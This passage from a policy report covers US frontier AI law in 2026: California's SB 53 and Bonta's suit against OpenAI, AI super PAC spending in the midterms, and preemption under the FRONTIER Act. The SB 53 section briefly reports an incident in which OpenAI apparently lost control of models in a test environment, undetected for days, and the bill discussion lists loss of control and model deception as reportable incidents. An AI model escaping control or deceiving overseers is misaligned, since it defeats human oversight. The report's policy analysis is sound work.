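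OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also said that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI. No court has ruled on the allegations.

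If Bonta's account is right, California's attorney general still did not know the full extent of the incidents after a law meant to reveal dangerous ones had been in force for almost eleven months. This is the best evidence that the reporting duty is too narrow. It is weaker evidence about how well companies obey that duty, because the law may not have required them to report most of the 80 cases.

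Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX a few days earlier. One was the Alliance for Secure AI, the safety group that has called for a federal standard. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on the competition law and argues that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing further harm. The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, so public statements about risk can become evidence in a case that doesn't depend on SB 53.

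### Whether developers behave differently

There seems to be no well-documented case of a company changing a decision because of SB 53, such as by delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Such a case would be the best evidence that the law makes development safer. OpenAI says that it strengthened its safeguards after the July attack, but the attack, the publicity and the threat of lawsuits gave it ample reason to do so without SB 53.

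Some evidence points the other way. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 53, assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year. Its most recent index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED. Alex Bores wanted New York's original bill to prevent this kind of backsliding. SB 53 does not forbid companies from weakening such promises, and some may have done so before the law took effect.

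The July attack shows that a large developer covered by SB 53 could still lose control of its models without noticing for days. It does not prove that the law failed, because SB 53 did not specify how developers should secure a test environment. Bonta alleges that OpenAI also broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would violate the central duty in SB 53, and proof of the violation would show that a written promise had not been enough.

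Wiener believes SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and extra measures against loss of control. Audits might well have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down would have helped less, because a company cannot respond to an escape it has not noticed.

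Much of what the public knows about the July attack comes from outside investigators, but OpenAI set the terms of their work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have asked about May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The Illinois audits will only partly fill this gap, because they check whether a company follows its framework rather than investigate every incident.

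Developers usually follow one set of practices everywhere, so comparing states will not settle whether these laws change behavior. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, though there may be too few of them for a reliable result. Internal records, such as minutes of release decisions, security budgets and dated changes to test procedures, would be more informative because they could show whether anyone at a company raised SB 53 before it acted, and what the company did as a result. Bonta's lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over some of these records, but one company's records after a major incident would not show how other companies behave in an ordinary year.

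## Campaign money, elections and public opinion

AI companies, their investors and AI safety donors spent money in 2026 to influence who would write the next AI laws. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Meta set up separate committees for state elections.

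### The money on each side

The spending totals and win counts below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; most other donors undisclosed |
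| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

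Leading the Future's $125 million probably includes money that did not go to its super PAC. The network gave the same figure in January for its fundraising in late 2025, and NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that this total included affiliated nonprofits. Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics, lists $75.1 million for the main super PAC. That is closer to the sum of the $54 million the network spent and the roughly $20 million it had left after the election.

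OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future. But the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The group's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, opposes state regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House's March framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

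Public First's spending is harder to check. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation leads the network with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its nonprofit does not have to name its donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found only $24.3 million passing from the nonprofit to the network's three super PACs in federal filings available before the election. The $63 million total may include ads about AI policy that do not ask anyone to vote for a candidate.

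Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. Neither organization disclosed this restriction until a reporter asked about it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The donation could still affect elections indirectly by paying for other work, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. It could also fund ads that come close to electioneering. One such ad told viewers that New Jersey needed "leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

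Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept).

Meta put $65 million into its committees to elect state officials friendly to the AI industry. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* names Texas and Illinois as the first targets, with money going to at least four Illinois legislative races. The Illinois House still passed the state's frontier law with no votes against it. In July and August 2026 the committees refunded $25 million to Meta, which called the refunds "adjustments", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

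Safety groups also lobby legislators directly, but it is harder to tell from public records who funds that lobbying. Organizations that lobby Congress must regularly report what they spend, but generally don't have to name their donors. Encode lists its main funders voluntarily.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the Midas Project and several other nonprofits that had criticized it, and asked who was behind them. It sent the subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, as part of a lawsuit filed by Elon Musk, one of its founders, to stop the company from becoming a more conventional business.

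Encode's Nathan Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics while Encode was working on SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had joined the dispute and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

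OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, since a group that intervenes in a lawsuit can expect questions about its ties to one of the parties. But this does not explain well why OpenAI needed messages to legislators about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great". Whatever the company's motive, a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena.

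### Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. He lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, by 39 percent to 35 with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed at that point. The group's ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees.

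Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, but groups that favored AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him. Jobs and Democracy spent over $13 million of that. Another $3.3 million came from a committee funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive, and $2.5 million came from a committee backed by AI workers and people in the AI safety movement.

More than twice as much AI money was spent supporting Bores as opposing him. But Lasher had at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's spending against Bores, that comes to about $18 million, nearly as much as outside groups spent supporting him.

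Lasher had other advantages. He was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director. Both endorsed him. On Kalshi, a betting market, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 percent the day before the vote. A poll in April had him nine points behind, and polls in May showed a gap of four points or less.

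Leading the Future's ads may still have lost Bores votes, since a four-point margin is consistent with a modest effect. But the attacks also brought him news coverage and led safety donors to spend more. The result is little evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from AI companies on either side.

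The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Scott Wiener

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco House seat in November. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat whom Pelosi had endorsed. With 57 percent of the vote counted, Wiener led 55 percent to 44, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

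Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report. The money could have helped, but Wiener was already the favorite. In June he led a primary field that included Saikat Chakrabarti, who had put nearly $10 million of his own money into the race. The Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026) attributes much of Wiener's strength to his base in the city, particularly among LGBTQ voters. He was also well known for his work on housing.

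Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but she said she backed Chan because she wanted more women in positions of power. None of these accounts mentions large industry spending against Wiener, so his victory doesn't show that the author of a frontier AI law can win despite a campaign like the one against Bores.

### Doug Fiefia

Fiefia beat state senator Dan McCay in Utah's Republican primary on June 23 by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. The White House's opposition to Fiefia's frontier AI bill evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

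It is less clear that the bill helped Fiefia. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, gave other reasons for the result in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026). Fiefia already represented part of the district in the state House and was popular there. Some voters wanted a change, and others resented McCay's part in redesigning the state flag.

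The national AI networks spent more than $1.3 million in Utah that month, but KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reports that the money went to congressional primaries. Cann did attribute another upset that night, the defeat of Senate President Stuart Adams, to an AI-related issue, but the issue was a proposed data center rather than frontier safety.

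### The retreat before November

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent its general election money mostly on safe seats, which helps explain its win rate of 85 percent, compared with Public First's 59 percent. The higher rate is therefore poor evidence that it had more influence.

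The competitive general election on which the network spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, so partisanship probably mattered more than AI policy.

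Many of the ads did not mention AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also tailored their message about President Trump to the audience. Voters who responded to such ads were not choosing between state and federal regulation.

Campaign spending does not guarantee that a politician will side with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

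### What voters say about regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21 percent said too far. In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little.

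In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group concerned with competition with China. About 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The difference from Pew's 58 percent does not necessarily mean that opinion had changed, because Pew asked what people feared the government would do, while Gallup named two popular goals.

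None of these answers shows whether people want states or Congress to write the rules. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption, commissioned a YouGov poll in late 2025 in which opponents of Congress blocking state AI laws outnumbered supporters by about three to one. That wording presents preemption as a loss. Someone could oppose blocking state laws and still prefer one strong national standard to fifty different ones. A fair poll would specify what federal protections, if any, would replace the state laws.

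In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face*. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

But a voter worried only about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about human extinction. In the same poll, 76 percent opposed a new data center in their own community. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Frontier laws like SB 53 do not address where companies build data centers.

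People may also call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly, yet rank it below others when they have to choose. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that polls before the election did not place AI high among the issues that decided votes. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points instead to the rising cost of living, the war in Iran and the losses a President's party usually suffers in midterm elections. Anger about AI probably helped Democrats in some races, but there is little evidence that concern about catastrophic risk decided many of them.

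### The midterm results

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, their first majority since 2011. Lau and colleagues report that the party took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

These state results may matter as much for frontier laws as the change in Congress. All three existing laws passed in states under full Democratic control, so six more such states give safety groups new places to seek similar laws. New attorneys general could also investigate AI companies after an incident, as California's and Alabama's did. But many winning candidates promised action on data centers and digital surveillance, which may take priority over frontier safety.

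Safety groups will gain two members of Congress who have written state AI laws, Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law, made AI regulation central to his campaign in a competitive district. California's legislature, however, will lose Wiener, who wrote its two main frontier AI bills. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

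The industry loses the Republican majorities that had twice tried to override state laws while offering little in return. It may still be able to block a federal law it dislikes, because Democrats don't have the votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

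Campaign money may discourage supporters of regulation less than it did before Bores's race. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects lawmakers to be "much more frightened" of voters than of AI super PACs. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still plans to spend again in 2028. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June 2026 to counter the industry's spending, says it will oppose the candidates the industry backs.

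## How much state law a federal statute should displace

In less than six months, the leading House proposal on frontier AI came to displace much less state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop any AI model. By late November, after the midterm elections, Trahan wanted to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to that change.

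### One clause in three versions

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on June 4, would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, whether or not those laws addressed catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause spared general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on how people use or deploy AI. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as choosing its training objectives, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

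The two sponsors defended this approach in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that many state efforts reflected "serious work" but that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines".

On July 23 they introduced a rewritten version of the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The section exempts general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own use of AI. The July clause was narrower than the June one, but it may have been permanent, since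 the summary mentions no expiry date.

The word "new" suggests that California, New York and Illinois could keep their frontier laws but not add to them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also describes the clause as overriding new state laws. But Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" existing statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. That could mean the clause would override these laws, or only that it would stop states from extending them.

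According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking the bill. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, an approach called floor preemption.

### The federal duties offered in return

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Those in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

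| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly audit of whether the company follows it; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
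| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

These tiers do not match those in the state laws. A developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework under California law, but the FRONTIER Act would not require one. If the federal law displaced California's, this developer would no longer have to publish a framework. A laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would also fall outside the upper tiers, because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending tests.

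The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. This official may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

Verification would go further than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a company keeps its promises. An IVO would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company would have 14 days to say how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. This partly answers Bullock's complaint that under the June draft a company might be able to ignore its auditor.

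An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned the developer and the developer failed to act. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main check on a lenient IVO would therefore be the Commerce Department's willingness to revoke its license.

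The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew a final order. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day.

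No state frontier law gives an official this power. The bill would also make it the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could not then cite that risk to improvise export controls like those the government used against Anthropic in June, though they might cite other reasons.

The July bill would require developers to report more kinds of incidents than the state laws do. It counts theft of model weights and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California said did not meet its threshold. The June draft had also dropped the harm requirement, but it gave developers 15 days to report and left out deception by a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July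 bill shortened the deadline and restored deception to the list of reportable incidents.

Fines for breaking the other duties could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million in California if a court there treated the delay as one violation. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue, but if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. An administration that did not want to punish a developer might therefore be able to file its own suit and settle for a small sum.

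The bill is weaker than the state laws in two important ways. First, it penalizes false information in some filings with the government, but its rule on what developers tell the public covers only knowingly false statements in transparency reports. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. Second, the bill does not protect whistleblowers. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, but not those who disclosed a serious danger that broke no law.

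The federal duties would also take time to begin. If the President signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until August 28 to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and companies would have until March 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks. IVO assessments have no fixed start date, because the duty begins a year after the department licenses the first IVO with the capacity to take on a client. If the federal law displaced SB 53 as soon as the President signed it, no framework rule would apply to California's developers for a year, unless New York's law survived.

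### Why the wording matters

Suppose a state forbids companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law regulates what a company offers to the public, which the June draft left to the states. But a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and training is part of development. Whether the law is preempted depends on which of two tests a court applies.

Under a facial test, the court looks at what the state law says it regulates. Bullock's example is the federal CAN-SPAM Act, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. The chatbot law would pass this test because it does not mention training. It could fail a functional test, in which the court looks at what the law makes a company do.

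The Supreme Court used a functional test in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had barred slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk, and had also banned the sale of their meat. Federal law controlled how slaughterhouses operated, but California argued that the sales ban fell outside that control because it applied only after the animal was dead. The Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If California's argument had succeeded, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on sales.

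Bullock expects courts to read the June clause the same way, which would stop states from regulating training through rules about deployment. His prediction is reasonable, but it is uncertain because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he concedes that the meat law's wording was broader. A state could argue that "specifically" limits the clause to laws that target development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects laws on how companies offer chatbots to be easier to defend, but thinks the line is harder to draw when a law requires changes to a model before release.

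### Five state laws under four clauses

The table compares the House's 2025 moratorium with the three later versions. TRAIGA is a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data. The last row covers a hypothetical law that would require an outside audit before each release and forbid the release if the auditor found an unreasonable risk.

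| State law | Moratorium, 2025 | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Falls: regulates AI models | Falls: regulates development | Unclear: the bar covers "new" duties, but the clause is aimed at this law | Unclear: stricter than the federal bill in some ways, weaker in others |
| AB 2013 | Falls: regulates AI systems | Falls: regulates training | Survives: not about catastrophic risk | Survives: the July bill has no stricter rule on training data |
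| TRAIGA's development bans | Falls: regulates AI systems | Falls: regulates development | Survives: not about catastrophic risk | Survives: the July bill has no stricter rule on this |
| Child-safety chatbot law | Falls, unless it is a criminal law | Unclear: depends on the legal test | Survives: protects minors | Survives, if Trahan keeps that exception |
| Stronger frontier law of 2028 | Falls: blocked until 2035 | Falls: blocked until the clause expires | Unclear: the audit falls, but the release ban may not | Survives, if it counts as more protective |

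The entries for the last two versions are less certain because they are based on summaries rather than the wording of the clause. The June column has some official support, since Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would displace AB 2013, parts of California's law on watermarking AI content, and the three frontier laws. But the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law.

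The choice between a facial and a functional test matters most for the chatbot law. AB 2013 and TRAIGA's bans openly regulate development, so they would probably be preempted under either test. They survive under the July version because it limits preemption to catastrophic risk, which makes that limit the most important change between the first two versions.

The 2028 law shows an odd result of the July clause. States could not require another audit, but the three subjects listed in the summary do not include bans on dangerous releases. California might therefore be able to pass the part of SB 1047 that Governor Newsom vetoed, but not the milder rules that replaced it. A developer would reply that Congress had given the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a release, and that a state ban would interfere with that power. A court could accept that argument even though the clause does not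 mention such bans.

### Who decides whether a state law is more protective

Floor preemption requires someone to compare how strict state and federal rules are. A 24-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 72-hour one, but other comparisons are harder. A state might allow ten days to report an incident but require reports on many more kinds of incident. It might make companies publish security details that federal law lets them withhold, which would inform the public but could also help thieves. It might ban a model because of its risks, while the federal test allows the model because its benefits outweigh them.

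The result also depends on whether the judge compares whole laws or single rules. SB 53 has a longer deadline and a broader ban on misleading statements than the FRONTIER Act. A judge comparing rule by rule would displace the deadline and keep the ban, while one comparing whole laws could displace both.

If Congress doesn't say who decides whether a state law is preempted, the courts will decide case by case, and companies might not know for years which rules they had to follow. Congress could instead give the decision to an agency, as the federal law on electronic fund transfers does by letting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state's rule gives consumers more protection. An agency is faster, but its decisions can change with the President. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew California's permission to set its own vehicle emissions rules in 2019 under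 Trump and restored it in 2022 under Biden. The present administration calls state AI laws onerous, so its Commerce Department would be unlikely to decide unclear cases in the states' favor.

Congress could avoid some of these disputes by defining "more protective" in the statute. For example, it could specify that a shorter deadline, a wider definition of an incident or an additional audit always qualifies. Release bans would need a separate rule because they raise the question of benefits and risks most directly.

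### Reactions to the three versions

Roll Call (2026) reports that Trahan had drawn significant criticism over preemption before the June draft appeared. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, said that "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a generational mistake".

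Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". The draft did offer something in return for the frontier laws, but Bullock agrees that it contained no child safety rules to replace any it displaced. Hendrix reports that leading House Democrats on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

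Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. OpenAI proposed a similar plan for frontier models that month. The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's plan as writing the three state laws into federal law and then preempting the states. The White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

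On June 16, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the draft, partly because they did not want to lose state laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material. The July clause addressed much of that objection, since such laws are not about catastrophic risk. It did not satisfy those who wanted states to keep improving their frontier AI laws.

AI safety groups liked the July bill much better. Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Encode's Nathan Calvin calls it "meaningfully better" than the draft but says important issues remain. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, which would remove the one-year gap in framework rules.

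Trahan's office chose these comments, so they do not show what safety groups as a whole thought. They still give some support to Bullock's prediction that narrower preemption would win over much of the AI safety community. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is a partial exception. The group credited the sponsors with improving the bill but called its preemption controversial and objected that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

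Supporters of a single standard also liked the bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised it for setting uniform rules instead of a fifty-state patchwork. The November version would give up much of that uniformity because each state could add stricter rules. It would still help companies by replacing weaker state rules with one minimum, but they would have to track every state that went further.

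This may explain why Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, though Lau and colleagues do not give his reasons. He supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. A Los Angeles Times columnist thought Obernolte had the best chance of getting a bill through Congress, because he understands the technology and his Republican colleagues (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

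Trahan may go ahead without him. The new Democratic majority could pass her version in the House, but she would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. In June she and Obernolte wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It was still in committee on September 17, when Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a bill that combined it with other parts of the June draft, Saxena reports. Lau and colleagues' account of the rewrite, published on December 1, mentions neither a hearing nor a vote. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
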